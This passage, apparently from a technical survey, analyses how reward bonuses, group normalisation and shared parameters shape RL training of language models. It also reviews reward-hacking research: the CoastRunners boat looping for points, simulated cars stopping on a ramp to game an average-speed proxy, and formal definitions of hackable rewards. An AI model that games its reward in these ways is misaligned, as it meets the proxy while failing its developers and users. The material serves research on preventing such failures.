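GRPO as usually implemented does not optimise this objective exactly. It estimates the penalty from sampled answers and puts the estimate directly into the training loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that this gives biased gradients. If the estimate is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty does not limit the bonus's effect, whatever the value of $\beta$.

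GRPO uses a different estimator. For a single choice between using the behaviour and not using it, the estimator's average gradient equals that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The table shows how often the policy would end up using a behaviour that starts at 10% and earns a bonus of 0.1 in each case, assuming that the behaviour doesn't affect accuracy and training doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

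| β | The objective above | GRPO's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

The differences at small $\beta$ fit a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026). As $\beta$ shrinks, the share left for strategies other than the best-rewarded one falls exponentially under the usual objective, but can fall in proportion to $\beta$ with the opposite divergence.

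Both columns also assume the model can represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the model cannot, a small $\beta$ pushes training towards policies that concentrate on very few answers.

### Why a small bonus can have a large effect

Making the bonus very small may not limit these effects, because group normalisation can cancel out the reduction. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and two of them earn a bonus of 0.1. Those two receive a reward of 1.1 and the other six receive 1, so the mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. The advantages are about +1.73 for the answers with the bonus and −0.58 for the rest. If the bonus is 0.01, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages are the same.

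The size of the bonus still matters in a group with both correct and wrong answers. In each half-correct group below, two of the four correct answers earn the bonus.

| Group of eight | Bonus | Correct, with bonus | Correct, no bonus | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| All correct | 0.01 | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| Half correct | 0.1 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 |
| Half correct | 0.01 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.00 |

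Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived this cancellation for a reward they designed to be small. They trained a language model on 30 competition mathematics problems without using the reference answers. In each group, an answer earned +1 if it agreed with the most common answer and −1 if it did not. Agreeing answers also gained or lost up to 0.05, depending on statistics of the model's word probabilities. This adjustment was so small that agreeing answers always scored higher than disagreeing ones.

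When all eight answers agreed, however, the adjustment was the only source of variation in the rewards, and normalisation turned it into full-sized advantages. This could happen even when the shared answer was wrong. The adjustment's coefficient almost cancels out in these cases. A small effect remains because the trainer adds one millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it matters only when the spread of the rewards is close to a millionth.

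Gwak and Ritter caution that the size of the change to the model depends on the gradients, clipping and the KL penalty as well as the advantages. Their trainer uses the sample standard deviation, which would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54 in the example. The size of the bonus cancels whichever standard deviation is used.

The problem is worst on easy questions, because groups there are often all correct. An outcome gate does nothing in these groups because every answer passes it. It helps only when all the answers are wrong, so none can earn the bonus. If a need-conditioned bonus is zero on easy questions, the eight rewards in an all-correct group are equal and the group has no effect on the training update.

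The KL penalty does little to compensate. GRPO usually applies it separately from the normalised rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the bonus relative to the penalty. In the half-correct group, the division turns a bonus of 0.1 into about 0.2. In the all-correct group, it turns bonuses of 0.1 and 0.01 alike into 2.3.

Normalisation can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated where a diversity bonus would balance the probabilities of two answers. With four samples per group, the balance point was 0.875 without division by the standard deviation and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695, close to the value calculated with division.

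When a second model scores the behaviour, normalisation can also magnify errors in its scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that updates become noisier as the spread of rewards within a prompt shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division step from normalisation improved both quality and diversity when rewards were noisy and closely spaced. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

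Without division by the group's standard deviation, a bonus of 0.01 changes the training update a tenth as much as a bonus of 0.1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, while another, GDPO, normalises each reward separately. A developer can also discard groups whose answers are all correct. The filter has to be based on correctness alone, because the bonus makes total rewards differ even when every answer is correct.

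### How a useful behaviour dies out

Without a bonus, training can eliminate a behaviour that would have been useful. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a model that answers questions about live video. The model can answer from the last few frames, zoom in on them, retrieve earlier events or wait for new frames.

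In their analysis, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-\eta$, and a tool call costs $\lambda C$. Using a tool instead of answering directly therefore changes the expected reward by

$$(1+\eta)(p_1 - p_0) - \lambda C$$

Calling the tool lowers expected reward whenever it raises accuracy by less than $\lambda C/(1+\eta)$. With the paper's settings of $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.03$, a call with the maximum cost, $C = 1$, must raise accuracy by more than 2 percentage points to increase expected reward.

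If every tool falls short of this threshold, subtracting the group mean gives tool-using answers a negative advantage on average and direct answers a positive one, so each update makes tool use rarer. For example, if 70% of answers are direct and the average gap in reward is 0.03, the expected advantages are −0.021 for using a tool and +0.009 for answering directly. This part of the analysis does not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

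The proposition assumes a penalty for using tools, so it does not apply as it stands to training on the task reward alone. Without the penalty, the expression is negative only when $p_1 < p_0$. But these are the accuracies at the current stage of training. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time without a tool and 40% with it, but would reach 80% with the tool after practice. The task reward reduces tool use now, and the model may stop using the tool before it gets that practice. The visual operations in Su and colleagues' learning trap disappeared in a similar way.

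A behaviour can also raise accuracy on some questions but lower it on average. Suppose zooming raises accuracy from 20% to 70% on a fifth of the questions and lowers it from 90% to 75% on the rest. If the policy zooms equally often on both kinds, zooming lowers average accuracy by 2 points and training discourages it. A policy that had learned to distinguish the two kinds would gain from zooming on the fifth where it helps.

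Once a behaviour is rare, training has few chances to make it common again. A behaviour with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples. In the other 92%, no sample uses the behaviour, so the rewards can't be used to compare using it with not using it. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to everything the starting model might do, but that probability can be too small for the behaviour to appear in the samples.

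The break-even points also show how large a bonus must be to prevent this. In the example with accuracies of 50% and 40%, an ungated bonus has to exceed 0.1. A gated bonus has to exceed 0.25, because the model collects it only 40% of the time. The gate therefore weakens support for a behaviour while the model is still bad at it. Once accuracy with the tool reaches 80%, neither bonus is needed on that question. Both still encourage pointless tool calls on other questions, which is a reason to phase a bonus out gradually.

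Li and colleagues used a more selective reward, which required a correct final answer and depended on how much a tool's result raised the probability that a frozen model gave to the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward zoomed in when answering 12.26% of test questions, and its overall accuracy was 62.57%. When they removed the reward but kept the rest of the training recipe, including the tool cost, zooming fell to 0% and accuracy was 57.83%.

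An 8-billion-parameter model from a newer generation kept zooming without the extra reward, at a rate of 15.06%, compared with 25.79% with the reward. This suggests that whether zooming disappears during training depends on what the starting model can already do. Both comparisons kept the tool cost, so they do not show what would happen under the task reward alone.

A bonus for one behaviour can also displace another. Zooming and retrieving earlier events may both be better than answering directly, but training compares them within the same group and favours the one with the higher total reward. If only retrieval earns a bonus, zooming is favoured only when its reward, after subtracting any penalties for using either behaviour, would exceed retrieval's by more than the bonus before the bonus is added.

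### Format rewards on hard problems

Developers often give a small reward for putting the answer in a required format, such as inside a box that a program can read. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse how this affects the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Let $r_c$ be the reward for a correct answer, $r_f$ for a wrong answer in the right format, and $r_0$ for anything else. Every correct answer is assumed to be in the right format. The expected reward for a piece of reasoning $z$ is then, apart from a constant,

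$$(r_c - r_f)\,P(\text{correct}\mid z) + (r_f - r_0)\,P(\text{format}\mid z)$$

The update has two parts. One favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, weighted by $(r_c - r_f)$ times the model's accuracy on the problem. The other favours reasoning that leads to the right format, weighted by $(r_f - r_0)$ times the share of answers in that format.

If the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, and 90% of answers are in the right format, then on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, the weights are 0.72 for correctness and 0.09 for format. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, the weight for correctness falls to 0.009, a tenth of the weight for format, which is still 0.09. Training on hard problems therefore encourages the model to earn the format reward instead of looking for a solution.

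For instance, if long reasoning sometimes runs out of space before the model writes a final answer, the format reward favours stopping early and guessing. The effect lasts only while some kinds of reasoning produce the right format more reliably than others. Once every answer has the right format, the format reward is the same for all of them and no longer affects the update.

Making the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer negative is not enough to prevent this. Zhou and colleagues note that only the differences between the rewards affect the update. Rewards of 0.9, 0 and −0.1 produce the same update as 1, 0.1 and 0. To weaken the incentive, the developer has to reduce the gap between $r_f$ and $r_0$.

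Even that may not work under GRPO, because the analysis of format rewards leaves out group normalisation, clipping and the KL penalty. If all eight answers are wrong and two have the right format, those two again get advantages of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58, however small the format reward is.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that divides the correctness part of the reward by the model's accuracy on the problem and the format part by the share of answers in the right format. In the example, the weights would be 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on format for both easy and hard problems. However, the trainer has to estimate the accuracy and the format share from samples. For the problem with 1% accuracy, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, so there is no correctness reward to scale up. If the trainer estimates accuracy from each group separately,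 the average weight on correctness is only about 0.07, still below the weight on format. Larger groups would bring it closer to 0.9.

An outcome gate removes the incentive completely by giving every wrong answer the same reward, whatever its format. The model then has to learn the format from its correct answers, which are rare on hard problems.

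## How training on one prompt changes behaviour on others

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update that makes searching more likely on one question can also make it more likely on others, including questions with no bonus. The break-even points for a bonus don't account for this, because they are calculated as if the policy could learn what to do on one question without changing what it does on the rest.

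Spillover of this kind could not happen in a table that stores separate probabilities for each prompt, because training on one prompt would change only that prompt's row. But the table would also learn nothing about prompts it had not seen, because a model needs shared parameters to apply its training to new prompts.

Training on one question can change a policy's behaviour on others through the parameters they share. Suppose a simple policy's log-odds of searching on question $x$ are $s + t_x$, where $s$ is shared by all questions and $t_x$ is specific to question $x$. If a bonus on question 1 raises both $s$ and $t_1$ by 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.2 on question 1 and by 0.1 on every other question, even though the policy wasn't trained on those questions.

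### How an update spreads

For a language model, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of one small update as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\, K, \qquad K = \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

The update trains on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with advantage $A$ and learning rate $\eta$. The left side is the resulting change in the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$. Moving the parameters along an answer's gradient makes that answer more likely. If the two gradients point in similar directions, $K$ is positive, and reinforcing one answer also reinforces the other. $K$ is negative when they point in opposing directions, and reinforcing one answer then suppresses the other. For a tabular policy, $K$ is zero for any two different prompts.

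Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives one reason to expect training on one prompt to affect behaviour on others. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the internal representations of different samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Tomihari splits $K$ into two parts. When representations are this closely aligned, the first part raises the rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. Only the second part lets the model learn to favour a token in one context and not in another.

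Training on a single prompt can change how a model answers many others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. The share of its test answers that gave a result in the required box rose from 59.6% to 97.4% within 60 training steps.

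A format reward, which rewarded any answer to the sail problem that a program could read, right or wrong, raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 27.6%, compared with 35.0% for the correctness reward. The formatting habit therefore spread from one prompt to hundreds of others. However, this model was easy to shift. Twenty training steps with a term that only encourages varied wording, and no reward for answers, raised the average to 25.0%.

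Training a model on one prompt can make it worse at others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on one problem, and the model went from solving it in 11 of 16 attempts to solving it in all 16. On a family of problems the model had already mastered, its successes fell from 64 of 64 to 23.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models that carried a style of answering over to problems it did not suit. The models could reason in prose or by writing code. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, a set of university science problems. As training went on, the models increasingly used prose on Minerva too. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

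Interference is sometimes small. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found few opposing gradients between correct and incorrect answers, either within a problem or across the training batch. *POPE* (2026) notes that the mechanism that lets related tasks help each other can hinder learning when tasks are unrelated or differ greatly in difficulty. A bonus's effect on other prompts therefore depends on which prompts the model treats as similar and what the reward favours on each.

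### Adding up the pushes

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, study how these effects combine when a model trains on many prompts at once. Their question is what happens to a wrong answer that the grader mistakenly accepts. They build on a decomposition from earlier work, including Tomihari's:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\big[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

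The left side is the rate at which the log-probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes during training. Each of the $N$ training prompts $x'$ contributes one term on the right. A term's covariance is positive if answers to $x'$ with gradients similar to $y$'s tend to receive higher rewards than other answers to $x'$.

The formula becomes easier to read for a single wrong answer $h$ that several prompts might accept. Suppose the gradients for $h$ are similar across prompts, with similarity $\kappa > 0$, and let $V$ be the share of answers to prompt $x'$ that the grader accepts. Considering only the effect of $h$ on itself, the contribution from that prompt is

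$$\kappa\,\pi(h\mid x')\,(1-V)\ \text{ if it accepts } h, \qquad -\kappa\,\pi(h\mid x')\,V\ \text{ if it rejects } h$$

Training on prompts where a given answer is rewarded makes the model more likely to give that answer on all prompts, while training on prompts where it is rejected makes the model less likely to do so. The decrease comes from the baseline, because a rejected answer scores below the average for its prompt. Both effects are stronger on prompts where the model gives the answer more often.

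If all prompts have the same pass rate and equal weight, $h$ rises when the share of prompts on which it is accepted exceeds the pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, an error accepted on 70% of prompts will grow. At 90%, the same error will shrink, because most answers are accepted and a rejection is penalised more. Training can therefore amplify an error early on and suppress it later, as the pass rate rises.

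Li, Pandey and Chen define the universality of a wrong answer, $u$, as the share of prompts on which it is accepted. An answer wrongly accepted on one of 64 prompts has a universality of 1/64. They point out that this raw share is often the wrong measure, because the formula weights each prompt by how likely the model is to give the answer there and by how similar the gradients are.

### The multiplication experiment

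One experiment tested the effect of a grading error's universality, meaning how many prompts share it. The task was small enough to compute every probability exactly. The 64 prompts were the products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the grader accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The wrong strings ranged from a different one for every prompt to the same one for all 64. The number of mistakes in the grader stayed the same, so only universality varied.

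The policy was a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. Supervised training first taught it to answer correctly 44% of the time and to occasionally give wrong answers that were also accepted. These wrong answers then made up, on average, 12.8% of the probability it gave to accepted answers. This share would be the same at the optimum under a KL penalty, because equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds, so any change in it comes from how training proceeds.

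The control was a table with separate parameters for each prompt, trained from the same starting probabilities. Each condition used ten random seeds, and the reported learning rate is the smallest that came within 0.001 of the best reward.

With the transformer, the wrong share ended at 0.025 when only one prompt accepted each error and at 0.160 when all 64 prompts accepted the same error. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. With the tabular policy, the wrong share barely depended on how many prompts accepted the same error.

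A transformer differs from a table in more ways than sharing parameters across prompts, so in another experiment each prompt was given its own copy of the transformer. The dependence on universality almost disappeared, and the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy when all prompts accepted the same error. This is strong evidence that shared parameters caused the difference between the two extremes.

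The evidence that training amplifies a universal error is weaker. The average over ten runs rose from 0.128 to 0.160, but five of the runs fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. Four ended between 0.14 and 0.22, and one reached 0.56. Without that run, the average would be about 0.11.

The direction of change also depends on the learning rate. The table shows the average change in the wrong share under Adam, a standard optimiser, and under GRPO with eight sampled answers per prompt.

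| Method | Learning rate | One prompt accepts each error | All prompts accept the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

In every row, the wrong share ends higher when all prompts accept the same error than when errors are isolated. Whether it ends above or below its starting value varies. At the lowest learning rates, even the universal error shrinks on average, and with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, even the isolated errors grow. The experiment therefore supports the claim that widespread errors end with a higher share than isolated ones, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether either will grow in a given run.

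Further runs showed why the share of prompts that accept an error can be misleading. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the model to give each error mostly on the prompts that accepted it. When a quarter of the prompts accepted an error, they accounted for 68% of the model's total probability of giving it. The model seldom gave the error on the other prompts, so they had little effect on it. When Li, Pandey and Chen started from a model that gave the error about equally often on all prompts, acceptance on half of them was not enough to sustain it. The wrong share ended 0.069 lower than in the table.

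The simplified formula for $h$ only roughly approximates the effect from other prompts. Its sign matched that of the exact effect in 93% of comparisons averaged over prompts, but in only 70% of comparisons for individual prompts. The effects it leaves out were about as large as those it includes.

### From wrong answers to bonuses

Li, Pandey and Chen did not test bonuses, so what follows is an inference from their analysis. Consider a bonus $b$ for searching, on top of a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As before, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the accuracies with and without a search, and $q$ is the share of answers that search. If gradient similarity depends only on whether an answer searches, and training does not divide by the standard deviation, each question contributes to searching in general a push of

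$$\kappa\,q(1-q)\,(p_1 - p_0 + b)$$

The last factor is the gain in expected reward from searching on that question. Shared parameters therefore average the break-even conditions of many questions.

Suppose searching raises accuracy by 30 percentage points on a fifth of the questions and makes no difference on the rest. If $\kappa$ and $q$ are the same everywhere, the average push is proportional to the last column below.

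| Reward | Questions that need a search | Other questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Blanket bonus of 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Need-conditioned bonus of 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

Like an error that is accepted on every prompt, a blanket bonus for searching pushes the policy in the same direction on every question. Most of its average push comes from questions where a search is useless. A bonus that depends on whether a search is needed lacks this uniform push, but some spillover remains. Its average push toward searching is still greater than that of the task reward alone, and it will encourage searching on easy questions to the extent that the model handles them like hard ones.

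In the multiplication task, a prompt that rejects a wrong answer makes that answer less likely. Here, a question without a bonus neither encourages nor discourages searching if searching doesn't affect accuracy, because a correct answer earns 1 with or without a search. Only questions where searching lowers accuracy or is penalised counteract the bonus. In the example, subtracting 0.05 for each search on the other questions would bring the average back to 0.06.

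The same reasoning applies to a reward that covers only certain prompts. Training weakens the behaviour on other prompts only if it includes those prompts and the reward on them favours something else.

The strength of these effects in large models is unknown. The toy transformer gives two-character answers, so when two prompts share an error, their wrong answers are identical. A language model's searches on two questions may start with the same command but differ in wording and purpose, so the similarity of their gradients has to be measured. Supervised training also planted the errors in the toy model, whereas a large model may discover its own. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that differences in universality could explain why some studies of language models find that training amplifies reward hacking and others do not, but they have not measured universality in those models.

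### Training as selection

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe another way for training to change behaviour on prompts it never uses. In their account, a model may already contain several policies, and training changes which one it expresses. They write the model as a mixture:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

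Each component $\pi_i$ is a complete policy that can behave differently on different kinds of prompt, and $w_i$ is its share of the mixture. Training adjusts only the weights. The weights are a softmax over scores, and each component's score changes at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar R)$, where $r_i$ is the component's average reward on the training prompts and $\bar R$ is the average for the whole mixture. The weight of every component with less than the highest reward provably falls to zero eventually. If two components tie for the highest reward, the larger initial weight grows relative to the smaller one.

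A component's behaviour outside the training prompts does not affect its weight. A component can therefore come to dominate because it does well in training, and the trained policy then adopts its behaviour on other prompts, whatever that is.

To demonstrate this, they built a model with two such policies. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". A policy named Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and one named Bob did the reverse. They used supervised training on equal numbers of examples from each policy to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to begin its answers as Alice or Bob about equally often.

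They then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, though the underlying questions were the same. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

The pattern held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also held without labels, when the two kinds of prompt were science questions and reading-comprehension questions. Training on reading comprehension raised reading-comprehension accuracy from 17% to 34% and lowered science accuracy from 37% to zero.

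In another version, the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names. One reasoned in English and answered only A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B. Reinforcement learning on B rewarded correct answers regardless of language, but the share of answers to A that used Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

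Training a policy on one year's questions and then on the next year's may not teach it to answer questions from later years. Three policies each answered questions labelled up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues put these policies into the model deliberately, so their results show that selection can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. In a less artificial test, *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on known mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with its own answer format. Reinforcement learning for correctness then made the models settle on one format, usually within the first pass through the training questions.

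Training seems to select among formats, usually favouring the most accurate one. In one model, however, it settled on a format that had been less accurate than another at the start, and overall accuracy fell. Training also changed answers within a format. A model pretrained on only one dataset still improved and followed that dataset's conventions more closely, which reweighting whole datasets cannot explain.

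### Where the two accounts differ

The drift decomposition can also describe the mixture. The mixture weights are shared parameters, and raising Alice's weight lowers Bob's. The gradients for correct answers to A and B therefore point in opposing directions, which makes $K$ negative. The accounts differ once we add the assumption behind each experiment, either that a behaviour reinforces itself across similar prompts or that the model can only choose among fixed policies.

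Telling the two accounts apart requires measuring traits that the bonus did not target. If rewarding searches mainly reinforces searching, a search bonus should increase searching on similar questions and leave other habits largely unchanged. If the bonus selects a whole policy, that policy's other habits should spread too, as Chinese reasoning did. A persona that links several habits is one possible explanation for how creature metaphors spread from OpenAI's Nerdy personality.

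The predictions also differ when the training data is mixed. Suppose 70% of the training questions carry label A and 30% carry label B. Alice earns more reward on average than Bob, so if the components are fixed, accuracy on B should still fall to zero. A model that can adjust its behaviour prompt by prompt should learn to answer as Alice on A and as Bob on B. Barzdukas and colleagues always trained on sets of questions that one of their policies could already handle, so their experiments don't test this.

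A need-conditioned bonus can still lead a model to search on every question. Suppose the model contains one policy that always searches and another that searches only when needed, and that unnecessary searches neither help nor hurt accuracy. If a fifth of the questions need a search, a blanket bonus of 0.2 gives the first policy 0.2 per question on average and the second 0.04, so training favours constant searching. A need-conditioned bonus gives both policies 0.04. If no other policy does better, whichever of the two was more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other, and that could be the policy that always searches. A small penalty for unnecessary searches would give the selective policy the higher reward.

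## Experiments in games and simulated robots

A well-known case of a misspecified reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise this score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

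The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It drove in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than human players' and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

The loop scored more because a boat on the course passed a limited number of targets before the race ended, while a boat in the lagoon kept earning points for as long as it stayed. If each target had counted only once, the agent could have scored just three targets in the lagoon and would have had to move on. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because, like the bonus in the bicycle experiment, it was not potential-based. But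 the score was the agent's whole reward, so the case is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a small bonus to a task reward that does depend on success.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a wrong reward more. They used four simulators, in which the agent drives some of the cars on a road network, tightens or relaxes social distancing during an epidemic, doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulator, they chose a true reward and trained agents on one or more proxy rewards that differed from it in a known way, for a total of nine proxies.

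The proxies had three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different measure of the same goal, and one with a scope error measures the right thing in only some places or at some times. The table shows what happened as Pan and colleagues enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

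| Error | Example from traffic | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | Average speed replaces commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | Speed counts only near a merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest abrupt change came from rewarding average speed where cars merge onto a highway. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other traffic, but above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. For example, one merging car might slow 20 highway cars from 20 metres per second to 15. The average across all 21 cars is then 15 if the car merges, but about 19 if it stays stopped on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition, and it was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

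They also varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement did no harm as networks grew. With longer training, however, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell. More precise control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect. A bonus that looks harmless in a small model or a short run may therefore need checking again at full scale.

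How bad these results are depends on what the researchers counted as the true reward. In the epidemic, the larger network brought in restrictions early and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse only because the true reward also counted the political harm of acting before the public saw signs of infection. In the diabetes simulator, the larger network lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so it scored worse on a true reward based on the cost of treatment.

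A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not always prevent these failures. Only the merging example had a negative correlation. Among the rest, the most highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

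### When no policy can exploit the proxy

One response would be to use only proxies that are impossible to exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would require. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

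$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms.

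The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic, half the time, has an expected value of 0.5 under both the owner's reward and the proxy. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but 0 under the proxy, so the proxy favours the worse policy. Language models also have random policies, because they sample their answers.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with almost every proxy. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and slightly changing a random policy can shift those frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Some shift will therefore raise one reward and lower the other, making the proxy hackable, unless both reward functions rank all random policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. The result also holds for nearly optimal or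 nearly deterministic policies alone, because small shifts are still possible among them.

Potential-based shaping passes this test because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected total. Most other bonuses fail, including useful ones. A need-conditioned bonus can leave the best policy unchanged and still be hackable, because it changes how worse policies rank against each other. A developer therefore cannot use the test to identify dangerous bonuses. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

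*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and proposes a definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Under the version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a search bonus, the reference policy could be the model before training. The bonus would then count as hackable if the policy that maximises the shaped reward answered fewer questions correctly than that model.

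### Why engineers give up the guarantee

Simulated robots train on many small rewards for posture and movement, so robotics seems a good place to use potential-based shaping if it is safe in this strict sense. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid that learned to run at a commanded speed and turning rate.

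Jeon and colleagues compared three groups of agents, training each group ten times. All the agents received the same baseline rewards, mainly for following the commands, with penalties for things like high torque and falling. The first group received nothing else. The second also received direct rewards at every step for an upright body, a body height near 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. The third received the same three terms in potential-based form, so it gained reward when its posture improved and lost reward when its posture got worse. The researchers compared the groups on the baseline rewards alone.

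All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 updates. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. Agents with only the baseline rewards tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this.

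Direct and potential-based shaping terms differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When direct terms had large weights, agents gave up baseline reward to satisfy them. The reward for staying upright reduced baseline reward the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Changing the weights of potential-based terms had much less effect. Raising such a weight increases both the reward for improving a posture and the penalty for losing it, so the two still largely cancel.

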